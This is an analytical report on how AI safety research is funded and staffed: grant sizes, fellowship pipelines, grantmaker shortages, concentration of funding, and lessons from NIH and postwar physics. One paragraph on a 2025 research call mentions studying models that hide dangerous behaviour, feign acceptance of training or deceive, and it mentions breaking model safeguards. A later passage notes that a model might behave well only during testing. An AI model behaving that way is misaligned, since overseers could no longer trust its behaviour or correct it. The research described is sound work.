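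Myers also checked whether winning changed what scientists did. He compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because some parts of NIH had less money to spend. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the competition's topic, but both effects faded after four or five years. The published version, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), adds that targeted grants seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

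These estimates make it harder to believe that modest sums can redirect a field. At $4 million per scientist, the $16 million grant to Johns Hopkins that worried Lentzos would have shifted the work of four biomedical scientists by 30 per cent. This doesn't refute her, because the weapons policy specialists she was concerned about need no laboratories and are probably cheaper to move. The estimates also come from small competitions, and scientists might behave differently in a surge like the one in biodefence, when colleagues, students and journals were all moving into the field at once.

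### What moving costs the mover

When scientists change subject, their new work tends to attract less notice. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) builds on research by Hill and colleagues, who found this "pivot penalty" in millions of papers and patents. Hill's team compared the journals each paper cited with those its authors had cited before, then checked whether the paper was among the 5 per cent most cited in its field and year. About 7 per cent of the papers closest to their authors' past work reached that level, compared with about 2 per cent of those furthest from it. The penalty appeared in nearly every field and has grown over five decades.

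Researchers who choose to change fields may differ from those who stay, for instance because their old work was going badly. The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a test of this because it drew in researchers whose old work was going well. COVID-19 papers received unusually many citations, but the advantage was smaller for researchers who had moved further from their earlier work. The solar-cell expert who wrote about infections among healthcare staff is an extreme example of the moves the team measured.

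A lower citation count hurts the researcher but perhaps no one else. Part of the pivot penalty may reflect lost reputation and contacts, since readers tend to cite people they know. A middling paper on an urgent problem may also be worth more than an excellent one on a problem that hardly matters. The pivot penalty is a comparison between movers and people who stayed put, so it cannot show whether a neglected field would be better off without the movers.

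People can change fields much more easily at the start of a career. Xiang and colleagues examined all 171,347 PhD applications to one large American public university from 2013 to 2023, and 38.5 per cent came from people applying outside the subject of their last degree. The average mover's chance of admission was 0.8 percentage points lower, against an overall rate of 15 per cent. A drop of 0.06 points in undergraduate grades, on a four-point scale, would have had the same effect.

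Movers who were admitted took longer to finish. At any given time, the average mover was 10.7 per cent less likely to graduate than a comparable student who had stayed in one subject, but movers published as much and were cited as often. The study covers one university and cannot follow the applicants that the university rejected. Even so, the penalties it found are small beside the $4 million that Myers found for established scientists. Newcomers will need jobs after their training, but a funder in a hurry will find it cheaper to train them than to convert professors.

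### What the NIH doubling did to young scientists

Congress doubled NIH's budget from about $13.6 billion in fiscal 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003, then almost stopped raising it. Laboratory heads spend much of their grant money on graduate students and junior researchers, who do most of the experiments. More grants therefore bring in more trainees, whose chances of running a laboratory depend on how many grants are available later.

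In the years after its budget doubled, NIH went from funding about 30 per cent of applications to about 20 per cent. The economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen concluded that the rapid rise and sudden halt in funding had been especially hard on young researchers, and recommended steadier increases. By then, scientists with PhDs won their first main NIH grant at about 42 on average, up from about 36 in 1980. Much of that increase in age came before the budget doubled, so the boom cannot be the only cause.

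A simple model shows how the trouble arises. Suppose 1,000 scientists each hold one grant, work for 30 years, and every five years train one person who also wants a grant. In any five years, 167 of the original 1,000 retire. Suppose also that nobody is waiting for a grant when the boom begins, that the boom doubles the number of grants in five years, and that everyone who misses out afterwards keeps applying.

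| Five-year period | Grants at the end | People applying for a first grant | Places for newcomers | Share who get one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | 1,000 | 1,000 | 167 | 17% |
| Boom | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,167 | 100% |
| First period without growth | 2,000 | 2,000 | 167 | 8% |
| Second period without growth | 2,000 | 3,833 | 167 | 4% |

The model includes no funding cuts, and the field ends with twice as many grants as it had at the start. Applicants' chances still collapse, because the boom doubled the number of people training successors, and the young scientists hired during it won't retire for decades. Those waiting for a place are also older each year. The field would have to grow by at least 13 per cent a year, indefinitely, to place all 1,000 trainees. NIH's budget grew by almost 15 per cent a year during the doubling, so for five years the system seemed to work.

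Trainees in the model have no way out, but many in real biomedicine take jobs in industry or never want to run a laboratory. Still, the pressure led four senior biologists to write a widely discussed protest in 2014. They included Bruce Alberts, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, and Harold Varmus, who was running NIH when the doubling began. They blamed the pressure on the assumption that biomedical science would always grow quickly. Someone from NIH's senior ranks told Statecraft, which publishes interviews about government, that few colleagues disputed that the system was in serious trouble.

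### How many people work on AI safety?

AI safety is now at the stage of the cycle where the system seems to work. The best public count gives about 400 full-time staff in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. The person who made it listed every organisation they could find, then estimated the size of each from its website, staff LinkedIn profiles and publications. The 2025 count includes about 600 people in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other work.

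The rise from 400 to 1,100 people in three years probably overstates the field's growth, because the later list includes organisations that the earlier one missed. The same analysis puts yearly growth at about 21 per cent for technical staff and 30 per cent for other staff. Counting back from 2025 at those rates gives roughly 570 people in 2022. That figure may be too high, because the rates assume that every organisation has always been as large as it is today. The field has therefore somewhere between doubled and nearly tripled.

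The count also leaves out researchers who spend only part of their time on safety, and it may be low for AI companies. It includes 30 people at Google DeepMind, but one reader of the estimate thought the safety team there had more than 40. Nobody appears to have repeated the count for 2026. If the number of people kept rising by 20 to 30 per cent while philanthropic money more than tripled, the money per person rose to about two and a half times its previous level in a year.

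### From a course to a job

Many people enter the field through a university group or an introductory course such as those run by BlueDot Impact. The next step is usually a fellowship, which offers a few months of paid research under an experienced mentor. MATS is the best known. Career grants help people who need time to retrain. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving handed its career grant programme to BlueDot on 4 September. The Long-Term Future Fund, an older source of small grants, announced in August that it was closing, though a successor has taken over part of its work.

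Most of the paid schemes for career-changers listed in cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) require neither a PhD nor earlier publications in machine learning. However, many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. Some people finish an introductory course expecting it to lead to another and eventually to a research job, then find that nothing follows it.

The fellowships' own results look good. MATS reports that 80 per cent of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, and that 10 per cent founded an organisation. Less reliable figures for other programmes are similar. MATS counts jobs at nonprofits and on AI companies' safety teams together, so the 80 per cent figure doesn't show how many people trained with philanthropic money go to work for the companies. MATS is also unusually selective, and its graduates might have entered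 the field without it.

Technical fellowships were on course to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the number of people the whole field employed a year earlier. This total counts some people more than once because they attend more than one programme. If 80 per cent of the graduates stayed, the field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people in a year. With one supervisor for every six newcomers, they would need about 270 to 330 supervisors, around half of the technical researchers counted in 2025.

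Senior people are therefore the scarcest staff. Organisations that lack them take on only juniors who can work almost unsupervised, and reject many who might have done well with guidance. Research managers, who need not be outstanding researchers themselves, and experienced heads of operations are also scarce. Advances in AI have made the shortage worse by shifting demand towards senior staff.

Funders have begun to respond. The newest entries on cleverhack's list include a paid fellowship for senior security professionals and a residency at Anthropic, lasting six weeks to six months, for established technical leaders. Myers's work suggests that such people would be expensive to move. The cost may be lower in AI safety than in biomedicine, since much technical safety research uses the same models and methods as the rest of machine learning, so an engineer can switch to it without retraining.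 The same overlap makes it just as easy for engineers to leave the field.

### Half a million dollars and still short of staff

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests what advanced AI models can do and how dangerous they might be, is an example of how far pay has risen. In March it advertised a research post at $285,548 to $503,116 a year (METR, *Member of Technical Staff*, 2026). Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, said this summer that it could raise the money it needed but could not find the people. It had 35 staff and wanted to be several times larger, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), reporting on a *Business Insider* interview.

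When employers say there are too few people, they often mean too few at the wage they offer. METR already pays high wages, but it competes for staff with companies that can also offer shares, and Anthropic's shares are worth far more now than in the spring. Coefficient Giving has encouraged the organisations it funds to ask for larger budgets, partly to pay higher salaries. If the number of experienced people is nearly fixed in the short run, much of that money will raise the pay of people already in the field and move them between nonprofits. Higher pay should attract more people over time, but supervisors take years to train.

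### Too few people to give the money away

Grantmakers are also in short supply. According to one estimate from early 2026, only 30 to 60 people worldwide worked as AI safety grantmakers. The table divides the money each funder expects to give this year by its number of AI safety staff, using Manifund's estimates.

| Funder | Staff working on AI safety | Expected giving in 2026 ($ million) | $ million per member of staff |
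|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 75 | 1,000 | 13 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 18 | 200 | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | 12 | 100 | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 10 | 64 | 6 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 3 | 250 | 83 |

The staff figures are rough. The figure for Coefficient Giving includes a share of its operations and communications teams, and the one for the OpenAI Foundation covers only the people it has publicly named. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also relies on 12 part-time recommenders.

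Coefficient Giving said in September that staff time was its main constraint. In the spring it had told applicants that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that when it hired one fewer person, the money usually went unspent for another year. It extended the application deadline in May because too few people had applied.

Sceptics doubt that giving money away is so difficult. They point out that several well-known organisations, including METR and MATS, could readily absorb another $10 million each, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund makes sensible grants using people hired for a month or two. Coefficient Giving replies that its staff spend much of their time finding founders and helping them start new organisations, which takes much longer than judging applications. It also sometimes limits its funding because a good organisation wants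 to depend on it less.

Both sides have some evidence. By 15 October, Coefficient Giving's careers page had no open jobs, which is odd for an organisation that says it lacks staff. It may have filled its posts or, like the research organisations, it may lack managers to take on more juniors. Meanwhile, the average grant on its main public AI list rose from $1.7 million in 2025 to $3.2 million in 2026, although the list omits this year's largest.

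The Survival and Flourishing Fund has instead spread decisions among more people. About 40 "speculators" can each approve quick grants from a budget of $400,000 to $500,000, and their combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million. This spares the fund's staff some work, but the chief executive of the company that runs the fund admitted that this year's main round had "created confusion and uncertainty". Some projects that evaluators had recommended received nothing.

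### Do the companies drain the field?

Competition for senior staff leads many people to say that AI companies are draining the field. Whether this charge of crowding out is fair depends on what researchers would otherwise have done and what they do at the company. Someone who leaves a nonprofit for a company's safety team may still be doing the same research, but if they later drift into making products more capable, the field has lost them.

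There is a good case for working at a company. Its staff can study models before release, while outside evaluators have to ask for access. Staff also have computing power that few nonprofits can afford, and can try to change how the company trains its next model. On this view, philanthropists who train people for company safety teams are getting what they paid for, though the companies could easily afford to train their own.

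Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR because he had come to doubt that inside an AI company was the best place to work. "Competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety", he writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He does not single out Anthropic, and thinks it is partly luck that its incidents have been less severe than OpenAI's. Josh Engels left Google for independent safety research at about the same time, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026).

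These departures show that people move in both directions, but they are weak evidence of how many go each way. The news covers researchers who resign with a public warning but not those who quietly accept a company's offer. Measuring the flow each way would require a yearly record of who moved, where they went and what they worked on afterwards. No public source seems to keep one, though the training programmes could ask their graduates.

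The companies have also trained some of the senior people whom nonprofits now want. Barnes and Benton both learned inside a frontier AI company how its systems work, which is useful knowledge for an outside evaluator. In September, Coefficient Giving opened Project Tailwind to recruit founders for ambitious safety organisations, and it expects many of the best candidates to come from the companies' staff. Once Anthropic's employees are free to sell their shares, a nonprofit salary may deter fewer of them.

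### If the money stopped

AI safety does not have to repeat what happened at NIH, because its funders pay for much of the training directly. NIH's trainees were mostly a by-product of research grants, so nobody decided how many there should be. Coefficient Giving and the other donors could shrink their fellowships if they expected fewer jobs. But they have been expanding the fellowships, and the trainees they attract assume, as biologists did, that the field will keep growing.

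If the field stayed at its 2025 headcount and one job in ten fell vacant each year, about 110 posts would open for at least 1,600 new graduates, so fewer than one in 14 would get one. The field has grown since that count, but even with twice as many jobs, six in seven graduates would miss out.

If all funding stopped, staff on the largest grants would have time to look for other work, because those grants often run for several years. Fellows, independent researchers and small organisations that depend on one grant at a time would be affected first, as they were when FTX collapsed. A complete stop would be worse than that collapse, because other donors were still giving then.

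Laid-off safety researchers would have skills that AI companies want and pay well for, an advantage that biologists in the 2000s lacked. If philanthropic funding dried up for reasons particular to donors, such as a loss of interest, most technical people could find work quickly. The field would still suffer, because many of the new jobs would have nothing to do with safety. Policy staff and the people who run courses would have a harder time finding work.

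A fall in the value of AI companies would be worse, because much of the donors' wealth depends on it. The companies would probably cut hiring at the same time as donors cut grants, and the new graduates would lose both kinds of job.

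## Which AI safety research gets paid for, and which does not?

A funder with too few staff can move more money by making a few large grants to organisations it already knows, so the shortage of grantmakers affects which AI safety work gets paid for. It is harder to tell whether funders also favour certain subjects, because public grant records are incomplete and each one categorises the work differently.

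### What the grant records show

Trace, Manifund's database of AI safety funding, listed over 4,500 grants worth $2.8 billion when *Announcing Trace* appeared. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the subject labels and that Manifund itself guessed some of the totals. For example, it credits the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund with $47 million of giving but can itemise only 9 per cent of that.

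A narrower tally, which counts only individual grants from philanthropists, governments and companies, comes to $764 million between 2005 and the middle of 2026.

| Subject | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Field-building, including training | 326 | 43% |
| Evaluations (tests of what AI models can do and how they behave) | 97 | 13% |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 1 | 0.1% |
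| No clear subject | 84 | 11% |
| Everything else, including policy and other technical research | 256 | 34% |

Two of these figures are misleading. The field-building total includes the £100 million for the British government's taskforce, which spends much of its money testing models, so evaluations probably received much more than 13 per cent. Interpretability appears to get little money because companies and investors fund it, not grantmakers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own teams, and investors put $50 million into Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools.

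By Coefficient Giving's own totals, its technical team's grants rose from 27 per cent of its combined commitments to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 to 45 per cent in 2025. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*, a machine-generated page, repeats an analysis that found 68 per cent of $28 million in recorded technical grants for 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks.

Policy funding is the hardest to track because the funder does not publish a separate total for it. Itemised grants for 2023 came to about $18 million for governance and $25 million for technical safety, which suggests that policy received about two-fifths of the combined total that year.

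The growth in technical research followed a call for proposals in early 2025, for which Open Philanthropy set aside about $40 million. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) focuses mainly on misalignment, the risk that AI systems might pursue goals nobody gave them and harm people in the process. It lists 21 research areas. Many involve experiments on existing language models, such as trying to break their safeguards, checking whether they hide dangerous behaviour or pretend to accept their training, and examining their internal workings for signs of deception. Open Philanthropy also asked for some theory, including why training gives a model one set of goals and not another, and for new ideas about aligning systems much more capable than people. The list therefore included the hardest questions, but a competent machine-learning group could start on most of it within weeks.

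### Work that can absorb $160 million

Most of Coefficient Giving's grants above $20 million for work on global catastrophic risks date from 2026, including $160 million for Resolution. Its $68 million for Epoch AI over three years is more than double what it gave Epoch in the previous four, so its yearly support for Epoch has risen at least 2.7-fold.

At $400,000 a year for each researcher, including overheads and some computing power, $160 million would fund 100 people for four years, a sixth of the technical researchers counted in the whole field in 2025. Only an organisation that intends to hire on that scale, or to buy a lot of computing power, can use such a grant. Epoch AI can, because collecting data on AI progress and writing new tests takes many people, who can divide the work among them. Redwood Research can, because its experiments involve running models, which takes computing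 power. Coefficient Giving encourages bigger budgets, partly for computing power, but does not want every organisation or idea to grow.

Research that needs a few people and a long time cannot compete on these terms. One example is corrigibility, the problem of building an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. A fund devoted to it gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round this year and $75,000 in prizes for existing work, according to Manifund. The $160 million grant to Resolution is about 770 times the combined total. This comparison overstates the neglect, because larger organisations also work on keeping AI systems under human control, and a dozen theorists could not spend $160 million, though they could easily spend $5 million.

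BlueDot Impact has made 1,276 small grants, averaging about $7,200. Grants between that size and several million dollars have been harder to find. The Long-Term Future Fund used to fill that gap with grants of $10,000 to $150,000, but it gave only $1.2 million in 2025, down from $5 million to $6 million a year. Its outgoing managers said they were closing it partly because of friction inside their institution over grants to individuals, companies and policy-adjacent projects. When grantmaking.ai, a Manifund project, offered $1 million this year, it received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, and the money covered 33.

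### Who goes without

For years, the easiest way to predict whether an AI safety group would struggle was to ask whether Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, would fund it. By 2024 it had stopped funding several categories, including conservative think tanks and research on whether AI systems might deserve moral concern. An evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) guessed that groups in these categories had access to only about a quarter of philanthropic money, and that they had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as other applicants to win a grant.

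The funder's staff made a similar estimate of the gap in Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), writing that they could usually offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal grants. They were recruiting donors at the time, so the figure is partly a sales pitch. Some of the advantage also comes from who the donor is. A European policy group, for example, gains credibility from European money. Still, if the staff are even roughly right, then by its own advisers' judgement the field's largest donor was leaving better work unfunded, which is a distortion relative to what the problem needs.

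The reasons for exclusion vary. The funder judged that most work on the theory of agents, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would make decisions and what would make it safe, fell below its bar on merit. MIRI, which began the work, argued that experiments on today's models might reveal little about a machine much more capable than people. Its critics replied that researchers can't tell whether theory detached from real systems is making progress. The dispute is unresolved, and a funder that rejects most such work is taking a side in it.

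Groups outside the United States often avoid American funding because they do not want to seem influenced by an American foundation. In 2024 this was probably true of more than 20 think tanks. Other funders have started to fill this gap. The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, and concentrates on Europe and Asia. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), Astralis and the Swiss funder Macroscopic offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. In September the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years.

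American law bars charitable foundations from giving to political campaigns, so a subject can have campaign funding that does not appear in grant records. Political action committees (PACs), which raise money to influence elections, have recently raised large sums. The best-known PAC opposing AI regulation, Leading the Future, started with more than $100 million but reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), PACs that favour AI safety had become a major source of funding by October.

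Advocacy for stopping AI development has had more trouble getting funded. In 2025 PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, was asking for donations on Manifund's public platform. Coefficient Giving does fund some advocacy, and in 2025, as Open Philanthropy, it listed a $2.3 million grant to Global Shield for advocacy on catastrophic risks. But it ended its support for the Center for AI Safety, which combines research with advocacy, with a $1.9 million "exit grant" to cover about a year. Open Philanthropy did not give a reason in the grant record.

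Jaan Tallinn, whose priorities include speed limits for AI development and off-switches, is the donor most open to restricting AI. Even at SFF, which he funds, advocates faced new limits this year. Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs it, refuses to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to support work likely to inflame public debate about AI. One of this year's evaluators also complained that the rules meant to keep advocacy projects from taking a large share of the money were confusing. The rule on violence is easy to defend, but the one on inflaming debate is much vaguer, and a campaign to halt a whole industry will almost inevitably upset people.

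### One funder for most of the field

People who advise donors disagree about how much it matters that Coefficient Giving supplies so much of the field's money. Those who want more large funders say the right test is whether anyone else could replace the main funder's money if it withdrew, and for the biggest grantees, clearly no one could. SFF's main round this year, 115 grants in all, totaled less than Epoch AI's one renewal grant.

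Organisations that depend on a funder change their behaviour before it withdraws any grant. An adviser to large donors has sat in meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan, though he also runs his own fund and so has an interest in the matter. Grant records don't show these questions. An organisation that guesses wrong might drop an idea the funder would have liked.

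A dominant funder's mistakes also spread widely. A programme officer who misjudges a subject can end research on it if no one else can fund it, and smaller donors tend to copy the largest one's assessments. People working separately in different organisations are more likely to catch an error than the same people in one office. A scandal at the dominant funder would also hurt the reputation of almost everyone it supports, and even the collapse of FTX, a smaller funder, did a lot of damage.

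Coefficient Giving accepts much of this. Its staff wrote in 2025 that other donors "can correct our blind spots and make new bets". For example, they had been slow to act on the view that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive, and were glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had paid for some of that research in the meantime. They also wrote that many of their strongest grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source, so a dollar from another donor can bring those groups about a dollar more from Good Ventures.

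There are also good arguments for concentrating funding in one organization. Coefficient Giving has more experience of AI safety grants than anyone else, and one large office costs less to run than several small ones. Experienced grantmakers are so scarce that new foundations might hire them from the old one, which would add funders without adding new opinions. Two funders can also pay for the same project without knowing it.

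The most serious objection is that a harmful project needs only one funder. If each funder independently has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of ten funders would back it is 65 per cent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. In AI safety, the harmful project might be research that makes models more dangerous, or a campaign that turns the public against the whole subject.

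The same arithmetic makes good projects more likely to be funded. If each funder independently has an even chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, a single funder would miss it half the time, but five would all miss it only about 3 per cent of the time. Having more funders therefore helps where failed projects merely waste money, but is dangerous where they do lasting damage. Funders can reduce the danger by sharing their assessments before they pay, provided they don't end up agreeing about everything.

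### Three evaluators and $31 million

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has tried to get independent judgement without setting up many foundations. Each evaluator estimates how much good each additional dollar to an applicant would do, and software turns the estimates into proposed grants. The donors then decide how far to follow each evaluator. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* also describes a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's views.

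This year's main round had three tracks with separate evaluators, and each track considered every eligible application. The total was more than twice the top of the fund's estimate, and most of the difference came from the track on AI and freedom.

| Track | Evaluators | Estimated ($ million) | Recommended ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | 10–20 | 13.5 |
| Freedom | 3 | 2–4 | 31.2 |
| Fairness | 3 | 2–4 | 8.0 |
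| Simulated average | – | – | 10.4 |

The three Freedom evaluators directed about $10 million each and the six Main evaluators about $2 million each. All the tracks drew on the same applications, so much of the difference must come from who was judging and how much the donors liked their choices. The figures do not show which mattered more. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor for the first time this year, which may also have changed the result. An organisation's budget can therefore depend heavily on which dozen people read its proposal.

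SFC can decline to pass on a grant that evaluators recommend, and it sought outside advice on 30 to 35 disputed grants in this round. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that nine organisations gave opinions, and that early messages had wrongly described them as able to approve or veto grants. The company's chief executive took responsibility for the error. Asking for outside opinions is a sensible answer to the unilateralist's curse. But SFC chose the panel from organisations it had already recommended for funding or worked with, and it wanted groups active in the same area as the disputed grants, so some may have been judging competitors. Outsiders can't check this because five of the nine have not agreed to be named.

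On 3 October SFF withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, because of public statements it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The fund did not say his research had failed. Donors may choose whom to support, but this subject has so few funders that losing one for reasons unrelated to the research can end the work.

*SFF is very suboptimal*, by one of the evaluators, describes a process that took far longer than the promised 30 hours, with faulty software and five months between the deadline and the decisions. The evaluator guessed that the fund's choices still achieved more than half of what a better system could with the same money. SFC replied that the number of proposals had grown from about 120 to 200 in a year, that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50, and that faster grants worth over $8 million had gone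 out in April and May. A second evaluator from the same round endorsed the criticism. Independent evaluation seems to take a lot of time from people who know the subject, and the field is short of that time.

### New channels, familiar donors

Lightcone Commons, which started this year, offers a simpler version. Donors see the applications and most evaluations before committing money, and those who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their giving. Donors pay a 5 per cent fee on top, of which 2 per cent goes to the evaluators whose advice they follow. The first round has been decided, and its evaluators included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, so the founders of the theory of agents again have some say over funding. Evaluators earn more when donors entrust more money to them, which rewards good judgement but also rewards recommending what donors already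 like.

Manifund's regranting programme goes further and gives individuals a budget to spend as they see fit. Manifund counts 331 grants by 22 people, averaging about $15,000 and totalling $5.1 million. That total is about half a per cent of what Coefficient Giving expects to give this year. Regranting works well for small bets on unknown people, which a large foundation has little time to examine. In *Regranting in 2026* (2026), Manifund asks employees of AI companies, some of whom have been among its best regrantors, to put their own money into their regranting budgets.

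These schemes add many more evaluators than funders. Moskovitz's money funds both Coefficient Giving and nearly half of SFF's main round, and he and Tallinn were among the first donors to Lightcone Commons. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both men's fortunes depend heavily on AI. If so, adding evaluators protects researchers against one person's bad judgement but not against a fall in the AI market.

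### Would researchers choose differently?

Many people in the field complain that money has drawn researchers away from the central problem of controlling machines far more capable than people and toward tractable ones, such as measuring what current models do. Researchers might have chosen the tractable problems anyway, since a problem that yields a publishable result in six months is attractive regardless of who funds the work.

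Counts of papers support this doubt. By a keyword search, papers on interpretability rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, although itemised grants for the subject came to only about $1 million. Papers on training models with human ratings, which began partly as safety research, rose from 25 to 1,777, and the same tally of grants included no safety grants for this work. Keyword searches are crude, but philanthropists paid for too little of this research to have caused its growth. Companies paid for much of it because it improved their products.

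Money does not fully explain the decline in theory of agents either. Even after its cryptocurrency windfall, MIRI turned from technical research to communications and policy in 2024 because it had come to think that research was unlikely to succeed in time.

However, the corrigibility fund turned away at least 92 applicants who had asked to work on a neglected question. Some of their proposals must have been weak, but a shortage of money clearly stops some people from doing such work, whatever most researchers prefer.

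In *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the organisers promised to publish every application, review and decision, which could provide better evidence. If they have done so, somebody could sort the 581 proposals by subject and compare them with the 33 that won money. A difference between the two groups would reflect the funder's preferences. If the applicants were already proposing mostly tractable work, the preference for it would come from the researchers, or from their guesses about what funders want.

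## Has money changed how AI safety researchers argue and check claims?

Rapid growth can change how researchers in a field think, even when no funder asks them to change. The clearest evidence comes from American physics after 1945, when student numbers and funding increased together. Kaiser (2012), in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, found that the yearly number of new physics PhDs doubled every 1.7 years between 1945 and 1951, whereas at the 1930s rate doubling would have taken 18 years.

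Kaiser traced how this changed the teaching of quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and smaller particles. The theory predicts only the probabilities of different results, and physicists have argued since the 1920s about what that means. In the 1930s J. Robert Oppenheimer taught it to about two dozen students at a time at Berkeley, and nearly 20 per cent of his lecture notes dealt with its meaning. Examiners at Caltech asked students to discuss the nature of observation, but by 1953 they wanted standard calculations. One student complained that studying "paradoxes and queer logical points" had been no use to him.

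*Quantum Legacies* (Kaiser, 2020) compares lecture notes from physics departments that grew at different times. Where classes were three times as large, the share of time lecturers spent on conceptual puzzles was about a fifth as large. The comparison helps separate the effect of class size from that of wartime weapons work, which might also have pushed physicists toward calculation. Lothar Nordheim had directed physics at the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory, but when he taught a dozen students at Duke in 1950, he began with what quantum theory did to the idea of cause and effect. Freeman Dyson, who had nearly three times as many students at Cornell, told them he would not follow the textbook closely because it had "too much philosophy".

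Textbooks changed too. American physicists published 33 quantum mechanics textbooks for new graduate students between 1949 and 1979, and only about 10 per cent of their 6,261 problems asked for an explanation in words. The most successful textbook, by Leonard Schiff, reached the theory's central equation on page 21. David Bohm's rival book reached it on page 191 and had no second edition in his lifetime. Class size may not be the only reason Bohm's book did less well, because Princeton had forced him out after he refused to name names to a congressional committee.

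Discussion questions came back when student numbers fell. Stanford admitted 37 physics graduate students in 1969 and 16 in 1972. In September 1972, 40 per cent of the problems in its main graduate exam required short answers or essays, nearly double the share of the previous decade. Kaiser does not regard the boom years as a decline, since students learned to solve problems that would have stumped leading physicists a decade or two earlier. But although no funder had asked for it, they spent less time on what the equations meant.

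Kaiser describes how Berkeley let a young theorist go in the early 1950s, although the head of department thought his research and teaching were more than adequate. His topic was too hard to divide into thesis projects for the department's more than 200 graduate students. AI safety fellowships last a few months, so mentors have a similar reason to choose problems that a newcomer can finish quickly, though nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

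### How the field checks its work

AI safety researchers publish much of their work on LessWrong, a discussion site, and on the more selective Alignment Forum. According to *From Paperclips to Bombs*, LessWrong's moderators read every newcomer's first contribution, and readers then vote posts up or down. To join the Alignment Forum, people must win the trust of its members, and working in alignment research is not enough.

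Many researchers skip journals and conferences. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, reported in 2023 that they gave three main reasons: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy. Speed also matters, since even the fastest conferences take about three months, according to Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research.

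In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) scored ten alignment papers on five research practices. Nine discussed their own limitations seriously, four reported worst-case results, and one met his standard for openness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. Navaie considers such checks especially important in this field because researchers are trying to show that something will never happen, and because a capable model might behave well only during testing.

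Navaie scored only ten papers and did so alone, though he is expanding the sample to at least 30 and adding a second scorer. His finding on replication also needs care, because a paper can hardly cite a replication that other people carry out after it appears. He didn't score older papers or ordinary machine-learning papers either, so his figures describe the field's habits but don't show whether money changed them.

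Cash prizes for forecasts about AI seem to have changed how people argue. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes a tournament on AI progress with a $50,000 prize pool that required each participant to publish at least three comments. The participants knew that sharing a good argument helped their rivals. One top-ten forecaster said they now commented less, especially when there was money to win, "due to realizing that it's better for me not to share". This is one person's account, but the rules do create that incentive.

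### A study that started with FTX's grants

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the social effects of technology, and four colleagues examined AI safety as outsiders in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), published in the online journal *First Monday*. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that they began in 2022 because they expected Sam Bankman-Fried's money to make a small, tight-knit community much more influential.

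Ahmed and her co-authors started with the FTX Future Fund's grants, then examined four activities: forums and careers advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. They concluded that effective altruists, people worried about human extinction and AI safety researchers had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. In their view, its recruiting and research reinforce each other. Ahmed also said on *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that the community's members build very quickly on forum research that has not been peer reviewed.

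The study starts from one donor's grants, so it was likely to find people who know each other. It also describes the community at a single point in time, so it cannot show what the money changed. Ahmed herself told Overthink that when people ask whether the community has distorted think tanks, polling and philanthropy, she answers that it uses them as their designers intended.

The special issue also had an unusual review process, in which its authors reviewed one another's papers. Jacob Metcalf, one of the editors, called the process "supportive" and explained that reviewers elsewhere had objected to criticism of the computing community. AI safety researchers could give much the same reason for building their own forums.

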